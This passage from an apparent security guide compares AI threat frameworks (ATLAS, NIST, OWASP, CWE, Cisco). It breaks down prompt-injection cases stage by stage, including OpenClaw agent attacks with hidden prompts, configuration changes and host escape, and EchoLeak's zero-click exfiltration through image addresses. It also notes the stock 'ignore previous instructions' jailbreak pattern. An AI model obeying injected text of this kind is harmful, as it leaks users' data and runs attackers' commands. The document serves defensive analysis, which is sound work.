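| AML.CS0048 | A researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, read credentials from a configuration file and used the chat box to make the agent run its skills | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, then direct prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation |
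| AML.CS0049 | Researchers published a skill containing a hidden prompt, which made the agent run their code on the user's computer | AI Supply Chain Compromise, then prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link let a researcher change the agent's settings and run commands on the computer outside its container | Malicious Link, then Modify AI Agent Configuration, then Escape to Host |
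| AML.CS0051 | Hidden text on a web page made the agent run a script, which planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts | Indirect prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation, then Modify AI Agent Configuration |

The full records are longer. PromptRiskDB, a site that indexes such cases, has a copy of the first record that lists ten steps with ten different techniques and labels the case an exercise.

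In the second case, the researchers exploited flaws in an API to make their skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour but does not make clear how many were by real users. The third case depended on an ordinary software vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253. In the fourth, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer wrote text that imitated the control markers in the model's input, so the model treated outside text as part of its own control scheme.

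MITRE then drew the attacks as a graph, in which each route runs from one technique to the next. Direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration came up repeatedly. Sundar calls such techniques "chokepoints" that attackers rely on. The idea is that a defender can close several routes by blocking a step they share.

How well this works depends on the step. Nobody can reliably block prompt injection, as earlier sections explained. Tool invocation is a better place to defend, and one of MITRE's mitigations is to restrict it when the agent is acting on untrusted data. For instance, software could refuse to run scripts once the agent has read a web page, which would have stopped the HiddenLayer attack. It probably wouldn't have helped with the exposed control panels, where the attacker typed into the owner's chat box and the request looked like the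 owner's. The remedy there is to take the panel off the public internet or require a login.

Configuration may deserve attention first. In the one-click attack, an intruder could turn off the setting that asks the user to confirm actions, so a company that relied on confirmation would lose its protection. Modify AI Agent Configuration was one of the main chokepoints, yet when the report came out, MITRE listed its mitigations as "Still Under Investigation", along with those for Escape to Host. An obvious candidate is to keep the settings where neither the agent nor a web page can change them.

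Many attacks can share a step without needing it. For example, the researcher who read credentials from the configuration file could have used them to log in to the connected services without invoking any of the agent's tools. To find a true chokepoint, a defender has to remove the step from the graph and check whether any other route still leads to the same harm.

The four cases are too narrow a sample to support MITRE's suggestion that the most frequent techniques point to "the most likely vulnerabilities". Researchers carried out all four, over ten days, on one product. The cases show which steps those researchers found useful, and criminals may prefer others. The graph is better evidence of how OpenClaw's parts can fail together than of what will happen to its users.

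The report also says that MITRE discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, and that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless "unique" refers to the particular flaws that OpenClaw users face. Several techniques in the report's table, including context poisoning and configuration changes, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. It is to MITRE's credit that ATLAS already had names for much of what happened to a new and unusual agent. OpenClaw's community has since used ATLAS to draft its own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the agent, its messaging channels and its skill marketplace.

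### AI techniques in ATT&CK

Until recently, a security team could look up attacks on a company's computers, networks and accounts in MITRE's ATT&CK knowledge base, and attacks on its AI in ATLAS. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, makes the boundary less clear. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the Enterprise matrix, the part of ATT&CK for company systems. The matrix now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection against AI among nine additions.

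The two labels appear to distinguish attacks that target AI from attacks that use it. Prompt injection belongs to the first group and overlaps directly with ATLAS. The second group is closer to what ATT&CK usually covers. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, the previous version, from April 2026, had already added two techniques on attackers' use of AI. Version 20 also adds a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

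AI changes ATT&CK relatively little because ATT&CK records attackers' behaviour, not the tools behind it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. A deceptive email, for example, is the same technique whether a person or a model wrote it. Prompt injection needed its own entry because it is a new action, and it also gives attackers a way into a company once agents can access its mail and files. Defenders who don't use ATLAS can now find prompt injection in ATT&CK.

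ATLAS is still the framework to consult for attacks on the model itself, such as copying it or poisoning its training data. But it now also covers attacks closer to those in ATT&CK. In the SesameOp case, the intruders used an AI service to pass commands to their backdoor, so they didn't need to target any AI the victim had.

ATLAS borrowed the tactic Defense Evasion from ATT&CK. In April 2026 MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, but the ATLAS release of late May still had Defense Evasion. A team that uses ATT&CK to record the break-in and ATLAS to record the manipulation of the model therefore has to translate between the old tactic and the new ones when it combines the two records.

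### Keeping up with new attacks

A record of documented attacks always lags behind the attackers because somebody first has to notice an attack, disclose it and describe it well enough for MITRE to break it into steps. This delay matters more for AI than for older software because companies adopt new kinds of agents so quickly.

MITRE has shortened the part of the delay that it controls. It now releases ATLAS updates monthly, while the last two major versions of ATT&CK came out in April and October. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a faster process for analysing major events, which produced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation six days after the last of the four attacks, but working that quickly meant leaving the list of mitigations unfinished.

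Speed helps only after someone has disclosed an attack. The OpenClaw researchers wanted theirs known, but criminals don't, and their victims often prefer silence. AI companies also see many things that never become public case studies. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and assessed how well existing frameworks still work. Those cases involve people who used AI to attack, so they are more relevant to ATT&CK than to ATLAS, but Anthropic alone had many times more cases from a single year than ATLAS has published since 2021.

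The "feasible" level is MITRE's other answer, and in principle the stronger one. It lets ATLAS list a technique before any criminal has tried it, provided that researchers have shown it working. It still leaves out attacks that exist only as a mathematical argument, like the undetectable backdoors in the NIST taxonomy, and attacks that researchers haven't thought of.

Filtering for "realized" entries brings back most of the lag, because it hides the entries MITRE added early. The shop's testers can use that filter to choose their first tests, but they should remove it before deciding they have finished. They should also record which release they used and keep some time for attacks that have no entry.

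## One prompt injection attack as each framework records it

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's Office applications. It let an outsider steal a company's private data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to click on anything. NIST, OWASP and MITRE all have entries that fit the attack, but each describes a different part of it.

### The attack in four stages

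Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts, without having repeated it themselves:

1. **Delivery.** The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions meant for Copilot.
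2. **Retrieval.** The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and copies the attacker's email into the model's input alongside internal documents.
3. **Instruction followed.** The model obeys the email. It picks out sensitive information from its input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. **Data sent out.** The employee's chat window automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

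Microsoft had safeguards at several of these stages, and Aim Labs got past them all. The attacker needed no account at the company and never typed anything into its Copilot. People accurately call the attack "zero-click", although the employee did have to use Copilot in the normal way.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in live use. Willison describes it as an extended variant of an attack that had already been seen in a dozen products and required the victim to click a link. EchoLeak's better claim to novelty is therefore that it needed no click. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

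### EchoLeak in the NIST taxonomy

By NIST's criteria, EchoLeak is a deployment-stage attack on a generative system, and its goal is a privacy compromise. The attacker's capability is resource control, because the attacker supplied a document that the model would read. The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify, but gray-box seems more accurate than black-box, because someone who knew nothing about Copilot's safeguards would probably have failed.

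The attack class is indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015. Vassilev and colleagues also provide narrower classes for what the injection achieves. NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", covers a model that leaks private information from sources it can reach, and one of their examples sends a user's uploaded data to an attacker's web address. NISTAML.036, "leaking information from user interactions", is mainly about a model that coaxes information out of the user, which did not happen here, but it is where they mention using images to carry data out. A tester would probably cite .036 after searching their report for the image trick, but .039 after starting from the stolen files.

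### EchoLeak in the two OWASP lists

LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, covers how the attack began, and LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure, covers the resulting leak. LLM10, Improper Output Handling, also applies because the chat window loaded an image from an address that the model had written. OWASP's current entry covers this use of images.

Reddy and Gujral also match the retrieval stage to Excessive Agency, because Copilot put a stranger's email in the same input as internal files. This match is weaker, since reading the employee's mail was part of Copilot's job and Copilot could not send email by itself. The entry is still useful if it leads a developer to ask whether the assistant needs outside mail to answer questions about internal projects. Reddy and Gujral think it usually does not, and suggest using only internal sources unless the user asks for more.

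The paper's table classifies EchoLeak using OWASP's 2023 numbering, in which LLM06 is Sensitive Information Disclosure. In the 2026 edition, LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption, so anyone who looked up the code in the current list would get the wrong category for EchoLeak.

The closest entry in the agentic list is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, because the email replaced the employee's purpose with the attacker's. The fit is loose because Copilot only wrote an answer, and the chat window sent the data. OWASP divides the two lists by whether the model is a component or an actor, and Respan observes that many real incidents fall on the boundary. The LLM list is more useful for EchoLeak because LLM10 points to the part of the product that let the data out, and the agentic list has no equivalent.

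### The chain in ATLAS

ATLAS starts from AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides into three forms:

- **Direct** (AML.T0051.000) means that the attacker enters the prompt as a user of the model.
- **Indirect** (AML.T0051.001) means that the model takes in the prompt from another source, such as a database or website.
- **Triggered** (AML.T0051.002) means that a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection. MITRE added this form in November 2025 and applies it only to agents.

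EchoLeak is indirect, although the employee's question was a user action and could make it triggered under MITRE's definition. Two of MITRE's case studies suggest where the boundary lies. In AML.CS0038, which MITRE recorded as indirect, a researcher emailed a hidden prompt to a user of Google's Gemini assistant, and it took effect when the user asked Gemini about the email. In AML.CS0037, which MITRE recorded as triggered, researchers emailed an inbox that an AI agent was monitoring, and the arrival of the message started the agent. In practice, MITRE seems to use "triggered" for cases where the agent starts work without anyone asking it to, which is narrower than its definition.

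These cases and a similar one involving Slack's AI assistant (AML.CS0035) provide a model for EchoLeak's chain:

1. Under Resource Development, the attacker writes the prompt (LLM Prompt Crafting, AML.T0065).
2. Under Initial Access, the attacker emails it to the employee (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AML.T0093).
3. Under Execution, Copilot reads the email and follows it (indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001).
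4. Under Collection, the model gathers private data from the documents it can search (RAG Databases, AML.T0085.000).
5. Under Exfiltration, the chat window loads the image (LLM Response Rendering, AML.T0077).

A complete record would also list the evasion of Microsoft's safeguards under Defense Evasion.

The technique names don't show that EchoLeak worked without a click, the feature that made it famous. MITRE's definition of LLM Response Rendering describes an image that loads without a click, but MITRE files the Slack case under the same technique, even though the victim there had to click a link. Readers can find this difference only in the description of each step.

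The ATLAS maturity levels can mislead here too. MITRE rates both the general prompt injection entry and its direct form as realized, meaning real attackers have used them. It rates the indirect form, the collection step and the exfiltration step as only demonstrated. A team that filtered ATLAS for realized techniques would see the general entry but miss the specific steps that took the data out of Copilot.

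### The CVE record and its two scores

The CVE record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), names the product and describes the flaw as "Ai command injection" that allows an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. It does not mention an email, a search or an image. The version field contains only a dash, because Copilot is a hosted service and customers do not choose the version.

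The record has two severity scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no privileges or user interaction, and seriously damaged confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. Under the scoring formula, the spread raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the ability to alter data raises it to 9.3. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and the data it searches count as one system or two. Either answer is reasonable, but a company with stricter deadlines for critical flaws would set an earlier deadline under Microsoft's score.

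GCVE also displays a November 2026 forecast that puts the chance of exploitation at about 7%. Such forecasts normally cover the next thirty days. This one is hard to believe because Microsoft had removed the flaw from its servers eighteen months earlier.

### The weakness behind it

CWE-1427 covers prompt injection, so it seems the obvious weakness to cite. MITRE added it to its catalogue in November 2024, seven months before Microsoft published the flaw.

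Microsoft did not use CWE-1427. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows an earlier version of the record that cites CWE-77, command injection, the parent of CWE-1427. The current record cites CWE-74, an even broader entry that covers injection of any kind.

MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 may justify this. MITRE advises that a different weakness might be the root cause when software builds a prompt from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". But the entry also describes retrieval-augmented generation and warns developers to treat external sources as potentially malicious, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether it covers EchoLeak. MITRE could fix this by adding a separate entry for untrusted retrieved text or by stating that CWE-1427 covers it.

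### The stages side by side

| Stage | NIST taxonomy | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | CVE record and CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Resource control | LLM01 | ASI01 | AML.T0093 | Network attack, no privileges needed |
| Retrieval | Part of NISTAML.015 | LLM01, arguably LLM03 | No separate entry | No separate step in the chain above | Nothing specific |
| Instruction followed | NISTAML.015 | LLM01 | ASI01 | AML.T0051.001, then AML.T0085.000 | "Ai command injection", CWE-74 |
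| Data sent out | NISTAML.039 or .036 | LLM02, LLM10 | No separate entry | AML.T0077 | Information disclosure |

Each framework records only part of the attack. The OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy are useful for naming the weakness that the attacker exploited, ATLAS gives the sequence of steps, and the CVE record identifies the affected product.

The frameworks cover retrieval least, although that is where the attacker's text was combined with the company's own. MITRE's Slack case suggests one way to record this step. MITRE labeled the planted message's entry into the searchable collection as RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). That label would also fit EchoLeak if a mailbox counts as a searchable collection, but MITRE did not use it in the Gemini case, which also began with an email.

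### Who can use which record

Suppose the online shop is building an assistant that answers staff questions from their email. Its developer would learn most from the OWASP entries, which treat the input and the output as separate places to add safeguards. CWE-1427 adds advice on how to build the prompt. The NIST taxonomy adds the assumption that some injections will succeed, and ATLAS shows which later steps the developer could still block. The CVE record is almost no help, because it describes somebody else's product and not how to avoid the same mistake.

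Reddy and Gujral's table of defences is more specific. They expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would not stop the zero-click leak, but that strictly limiting the addresses from which the chat window can load images would. They base this on reasoning. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

A tester can turn the ATLAS chain into a series of checks: whether outside mail reaches the model, whether the model follows instructions in it, and whether the chat window contacts an unknown address. The last check is worth running separately even if the model follows none of the tester's injections, because a later model may. NIST's criteria help the tester find related cases, such as a planted email that stops the assistant from working. A tester with only LLM01 or ASI01 would know to try an injection, but might stop once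 the model had followed it. The CVE record and CWE-74 would add only that the product had an injection flaw that leaked data.

An incident responder would start with the CVE record to determine whether the company used the affected product. The record also includes the US cybersecurity agency's assessment from June 2025 that there was no known exploitation. The responder needs logs to find out whether anybody read the company's data before the fix, because the CVE record can't show this. The ATLAS chain suggests checking incoming mail, Copilot's searches and outgoing requests. The NIST, OWASP and CWE labels are useful later, for filing the incident alongside similar ones.

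Some of those logs may belong to the supplier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while it was connected to a user's Gmail. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so the theft might have left no trace in the victim's browser or on their company's computers.

An auditor would want the CVE number and its scores as evidence that the company tracked the flaw, and a statement from Microsoft that it had applied the fix. The OWASP, NIST and CWE entries provide headings under which the company should have safeguards, but they are not evidence that it has any. With the ATLAS chain, the auditor can ask which safeguard covers each step. Reddy and Gujral match the steps to security controls from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue, and an auditor can check for each control. For example, they pair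 retrieval with least privilege, and sending data with rules on where information may flow.

### Four definitions of prompt injection

The records also disagree about what prompt injection is.

| Source | Covers jailbreaks? | Needs an attacker? | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Only some, but the index blurs this | Yes | A method of attack |
| OWASP LLM01 | Yes | No | A vulnerability |
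| ATLAS AML.T0051 | Has a separate technique, with some overlap | Yes | A method of attack |
| CWE-1427 | May need a different weakness | No | A flaw in how software builds prompts |

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection, much as Willison does, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the developer. They define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user to get around restrictions on its output, so a person who jailbreaks a model with no system prompt has not injected anything. But their index labels all direct prompting attacks "Prompt Injection" (NISTAML.018), and their text lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, where the attacker is by definition not the main user.

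OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and states that both direct and indirect injection can be accidental. The 2026 entry also covers input from both legitimate users and malicious actors, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This broad scope is useful to developers, who have to fix the application whether or not anyone meant harm, but less useful to investigators, because it puts accidental and malicious injections in the same category.

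MITRE gives jailbreaks their own technique in ATLAS, AML.T0054. It is broader than most people's idea of a jailbreak because it includes changing a model's weights to remove its refusals, which requires no prompt. It also overlaps with prompt injection, AML.T0051. MITRE lists telling a model to ignore its previous instructions as a jailbreaking strategy, and says prompt injections are often designed to make a model ignore its original instructions. A prompt telling a model to ignore its instructions could therefore be recorded under either technique or both.

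CWE-1427 describes a flaw, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for the entry, but notes that the term describes an attack and that the attack may succeed because of other weaknesses. Of the four sources, this one distinguishes most clearly between flaw and method. None of the four defines prompt injection as a harm. The harm in EchoLeak was data disclosure, but the same method could also have produced a false answer.

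### How the count changes

The three events considered here are EchoLeak, Willison's example of the chatbot that answered as a gerbil, and a case in which a user persuades a model with no system prompt to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

All three events are prompt injections under OWASP's definition. Two qualify under NIST's index: EchoLeak and the jailbreak, which falls under NISTAML.018. The gerbil chatbot does not, because nobody attacked it. Only EchoLeak meets the definition in NIST's glossary. ATLAS also gives one, or two if the analyst classifies the jailbreak as direct injection, which MITRE says an attacker may use to generate harmful content. None of the three has a CVE record citing CWE-1427, since Microsoft cited CWE-74 for EchoLeak and the other two events have no CVE record.

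That last method misses many vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in a version that includes records from August 2026, lists only 19 under CWE-1427. No list built this way includes EchoLeak, probably the best-known prompt injection flaw.

EchoLeak's own record labels it an information disclosure vulnerability in the title, command injection in the description, and only "Injection" in the weakness field. A classifier could therefore count it as either a disclosure or an injection. This labelling problem may also have affected OWASP's incident data.

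The count also depends on the unit. EchoLeak is one CVE record and would be one ATLAS case study with at least five techniques. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so thousands of companies may have been exposed to EchoLeak, but none is known to have lost data. A published total is of little use unless readers know which of these it counts.

### Connecting the records

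A company that wants a full account of an attack like EchoLeak has to assemble one itself, and the published links between frameworks help only partly. The mappings in OWASP's 2026 edition form a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's entries to another's. A reader can use it to find entries similar to LLM01 in other frameworks, but it doesn't give the order of events in a particular case.

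MITRE's own catalogues are not fully connected either. The entry for CWE-1427 (*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*) in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists no related attack techniques or defences. GCVE instead uses a model to suggest vulnerabilities whose descriptions resemble EchoLeak's, with a warning that the search's accuracy has not been measured.

If the shop suffered a similar attack, its staff could keep one file organised by stage. For each stage, the file would list the ATLAS technique, the evidence for it and the safeguard that failed. It would also give the NIST and OWASP identifiers with their editions, the weakness, and the CVE number if one exists. The staff would have to add the date of the fix, what it changed and whose data left the company, because a framework entry for a type of attack cannot include them.

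## How the scopes differ and what falls outside them

Every framework the online shop might use has an entry for some part of an attack like EchoLeak. Other failures fit few or none of the frameworks. For example, a supplier can serve a cheaper model than the customer pays for, or an agent that nobody has attacked can break into a stranger's computer. Whether a framework has an entry for such failures depends on its scope, especially on whether it covers only events that involve an attacker.

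Two broader schemes cover both attacks and harmful content, such as hate speech or false medical advice. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. The other is the *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024 to accompany its general framework for managing AI risk.

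### The frameworks side by side

| | NIST attack taxonomy | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | Cisco framework | NIST Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | Class of attack | Risk | Risk | Technique, linked to case studies | Attack subtechnique or type of harmful content | Risk |
| Systems covered | Predictive and generative AI | Applications built on LLMs | AI agents | AI of all kinds, and some ordinary company systems | AI of all kinds, including systems that use images, audio and sensors | Generative AI |
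| Attacker required? | Yes | No | No | Yes | For attacks, but not for content | No |
| Evidence for entry | Mainly published research | Expert vote and incident records | Expert drafting and review | At least a research demonstration | Cisco's own research and a review of published work | Consultation and published research |
| Ranking | None | 1 to 10 | Numbered, with no published vote | None, but each technique has a maturity level | None overall | None |
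| Safeguards | Described with their limits | Advice in each entry | Advice in each entry | Mitigations linked to techniques | Incomplete at launch | More than 200 suggested actions |
| Updates | Yearly in theory, but the latest draft took 20 months | Three editions since 2023 | One edition so far | Monthly | As new threats emerge | First issued in July 2024 |

ATLAS includes attacks whose victims may not use AI at all. In the July 2026 release, MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to, and one label is "Enterprise". Techniques with that label include stealing passwords from a computer's operating system and using an LLM to write malicious commands. The NIST taxonomy leaves ordinary break-ins to other frameworks, so a team that switches from ATLAS to NIST loses these techniques.

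Frequent updates to ATLAS affect anyone who uses it to choose tests. Between February and July 2026, MITRE raised its rating for the destruction of data through an agent's tools from "demonstrated" to "realized." A team still using the February ratings would give tests for this technique too low a priority.

### Six goals for models sold as a service

Most companies rent a model from a provider and reach it over the internet. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement Model-as-a-Service in *From Models to Services*. They define six security goals for it and check seven groups of frameworks and regulations against those goals.

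| Goal | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| G1, model and application confidentiality | The model's weights, design and identity, and the developer's system prompt, stay secret | A customer extracts the shop's system prompt |
| G2, user and data confidentiality | Prompts, answers, retrieved documents and training data reach only authorised people | Another of the provider's clients works out the shop's prompts from response times |
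| G3, behavioural integrity | The model follows the provider's policy and respects the order of priority between developer and user | A jailbreak or a prompt injection |
| G4, service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill it agreed to, and model files run no hidden code | The provider substitutes a cheaper model |
| G5, availability and cost | The service keeps responding, and its costs stay bounded, when the input is hostile | A planted web page makes the model reason at great length at the shop's expense |
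| G6, accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and models to their source and audit the model's behaviour | Someone strips the hidden watermark from generated text |

G4 is the least familiar of these goals, and Zhou and colleagues define it mathematically. For every request x in the agreed workload, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M\* is the model the customer contracted for and S is whatever the provider actually runs. S(x) and M\*(x) are the probabilities each assigns to every possible complete output, including reasoning that the customer never sees. D is an agreed measure of the distance between the two, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between computers. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price and c is the amount billed. At £10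 per million tokens, a request that used 2,000 tokens should cost 2p. If the provider reports 3,000 tokens and charges 3p, it violates G4 regardless of the quality of the answer.

A customer who sees only individual answers can't detect either violation. Providers often bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which can outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. On the first condition, Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine providers that served openly released Llama models in mid-2024. The outputs of 11 of the 31 endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model) differed statistically from those of the original weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, which need not be fraud, but the customer still got something other than the advertised model.

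The auditors used a test that customers can run themselves. It compares samples from the service with samples from the reference weights, using about ten samples per prompt. Its median chance of detecting the distortions tried was 77.4%. The test can't check the bill, and it can't confirm a closed model's identity because the customer has no reference weights. Comparing new samples with old ones may still reveal a change in a closed model.

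Service integrity affects security testing. If the shop tests its assistant in March and the provider changes the model without notice in April, the results are for a model the shop no longer uses.

### What the frameworks cover

Zhou and colleagues count a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it. They count it as partially covered if the framework addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category. The table gives the ratings for four of the seven groups.

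| Framework | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | G6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 edition | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partial | Covered | No entry cited |
| MITRE ATLAS | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partial | Covered | No entry cited |
| NIST risk framework and Generative AI Profile | Partial | Covered | Covered | Partial | Not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | No article cited | Covered |

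G4 is partial in all four rows for nearly the same reason. OWASP's Supply Chain entry and the matching ATLAS technique cover downloaded malicious files, and NIST's profile covers third-party components, but none of the seven groups requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

The EU's ratings for G1 to G3 are partial for a different reason. The relevant articles set security requirements only for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the shop's assistant might fall outside both categories.

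NIST's profile gets "not covered" for G5 because resource abuse is not among its risks. This omission matters in practice. In an attack called OverThink, researchers planted decoy reasoning problems in content that a model would retrieve. The model gave the same final answer but took up to 46 times as long on one set of questions. Developers usually pay by the token, so an outsider who plants such content can increase their bill.

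The rating is a little harsh, however, because the profile's information security heading mentions attacks on a system's availability. That could count as partial coverage through a neighbouring category under the study's rule. NIST's attack taxonomy, which the study doesn't rate, also lists disrupting availability as one of attackers' main goals. A company that uses both NIST documents is therefore better covered than the table suggests, although neither document discusses the bill as much as OWASP does.

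Even where frameworks list G5, research on how to achieve it lags. Zhou and colleagues also examined 120 research studies, and none of the 50 that propose defences targets G5. The spending caps that OWASP recommends limit the damage, but an attacker who exhausts the shop's budget can still put its assistant out of service for the day. G3 appears in 53 of the 120 studies, while G4, G5 and G6 together appear in only 16. NIST's taxonomy draws on such research, so it can easily inherit this imbalance.

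The study used OWASP's 2025 edition, so its codes no longer match the current list. LLM10, which it cites for G5, was Unbounded Consumption in 2025 and is now Improper Output Handling. The new edition probably wouldn't change the ratings, since none of its ten entries covers a provider that substitutes a model or inflates a bill.

The ratings are also a poor measure of depth, because one OWASP entry can earn the same "covered" rating as a dozen ATLAS techniques. G2 alone includes very different leaks. In one, a chatbot reveals a customer's address. Another can occur when a provider stores recent prompts to save time. Researchers who audited 17 providers in 2024 found such storage at eight, and seven of those shared it between customers, so one customer could test guesses about another's prompt by timing the response. A developer can prevent the chatbot leak by restricting the search step,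 but this does not prevent the timing leak.

Zhou and colleagues designed their goals around what a customer buys, which helps explain why frameworks designed around attacks miss part of G4. They exclude factual errors that no adversary caused, such as a returns policy that a model made up, although the OWASP list has an entry for this kind of error.

### Attacks and harmful content in one scheme

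Cisco's framework does cover the invented policy, because half of it classifies harmful content, whether or not an attacker provoked it. The other half classifies attacks.

Chang and colleagues describe attacks at four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method of getting it, a subtechnique is a variant of the method, and a procedure is the exact steps or code. For example, the objective Goal Hijacking (OB-001) contains the technique Direct Prompt Injection (AITech-1.1). The first release had 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but no count of procedures, which are too numerous and change too quickly. Separate lists, linked to the main taxonomy, cover 14 threats to Model Context Protocol connections and 22 threats to the supply chain.

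The content half has 25 categories in five groups. The largest group, safety harms and toxicity, has sixteen, ranging from profanity to terrorism. The integrity group has four, which are misinformation and unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice. The other groups are cybersecurity (two categories), intellectual property (two) and privacy (one).

With both halves, a tester can record the method and the result separately. If somebody jailbreaks the shop's assistant into writing hate speech, the tester can cite both the jailbreak technique and the hate speech category. OWASP's incident data may not have separated method and result this way.

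NIST's profile is also broad, but much less detailed. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities
- Confabulation, meaning false output that the model presents confidently
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content
- Data privacy
- Environmental impacts
- Harmful bias or homogenization
- Human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
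- Information integrity, which includes disinformation
- Information security
- Intellectual property
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content
- Value chain and component integration

A manager can read this list in a minute and notice that nobody has considered, for example, bias in the shop's product recommendations. The list is of little help in recording an attack, because prompt injection and data poisoning both come under information security, and a developer would learn almost nothing from a report that named only that category.

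Cisco's scheme is more precise, but it is so broad that using it in full would take many test runs. Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether various jailbreaks can produce each type of harmful content. Pairing all 40 techniques with all 25 categories would give 1,000 combinations, and 20 attempts at each would take 20,000 runs. Many pairs make no sense (stealing a model's weights doesn't produce hate speech, for example), so testers have to decide which ones matter, and the framework doesn't rank the techniques to help them.

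Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective, which also makes some of their categories look more precise than they are. For example, they place Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise while acknowledging that it helps with nearly every other objective. A team that planned its tests by objective and skipped the supply chain would miss Detection Evasion.

The comparison with other frameworks is the least reliable part of the Cisco report. Of the seven dimensions it rates, Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and OWASP get one each. One of the dimensions is "unified integration", which is what Cisco set out to build. Cisco also gave itself a "yes" for multi-agent systems and tools, although it had yet to publish its planned agentic taxonomy. OWASP gets a "no" for content safety despite having an entry for misinformation, which is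 one of Cisco's own content categories.

Cisco has a commercial reason to present the alternatives as incomplete, because buyers who adopt its categories may find that its products fit them well. The categories can still be useful to a company that buys nothing from Cisco. Cisco employees helped write the NIST taxonomy and review OWASP's agentic list, so the company is not simply a rival of those projects. It makes sense to judge the catalogue by its entries and ignore the scorecard.

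One of the broad lists is enough for a small company to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole type of harm. Describing test results requires the more specific entries in ATLAS or Cisco's framework, because developers have to know what to fix.

### Claimed gaps in ATLAS for networks of agents

Chang and colleagues also give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools. That rating was already wrong about tools when they published it in December 2025, because MITRE had added several techniques that involve agents' tools in September.

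MITRE has since gone further. AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which it added in March 2026 and divided into three forms in July, covers MCP servers as well as tools installed on a computer:

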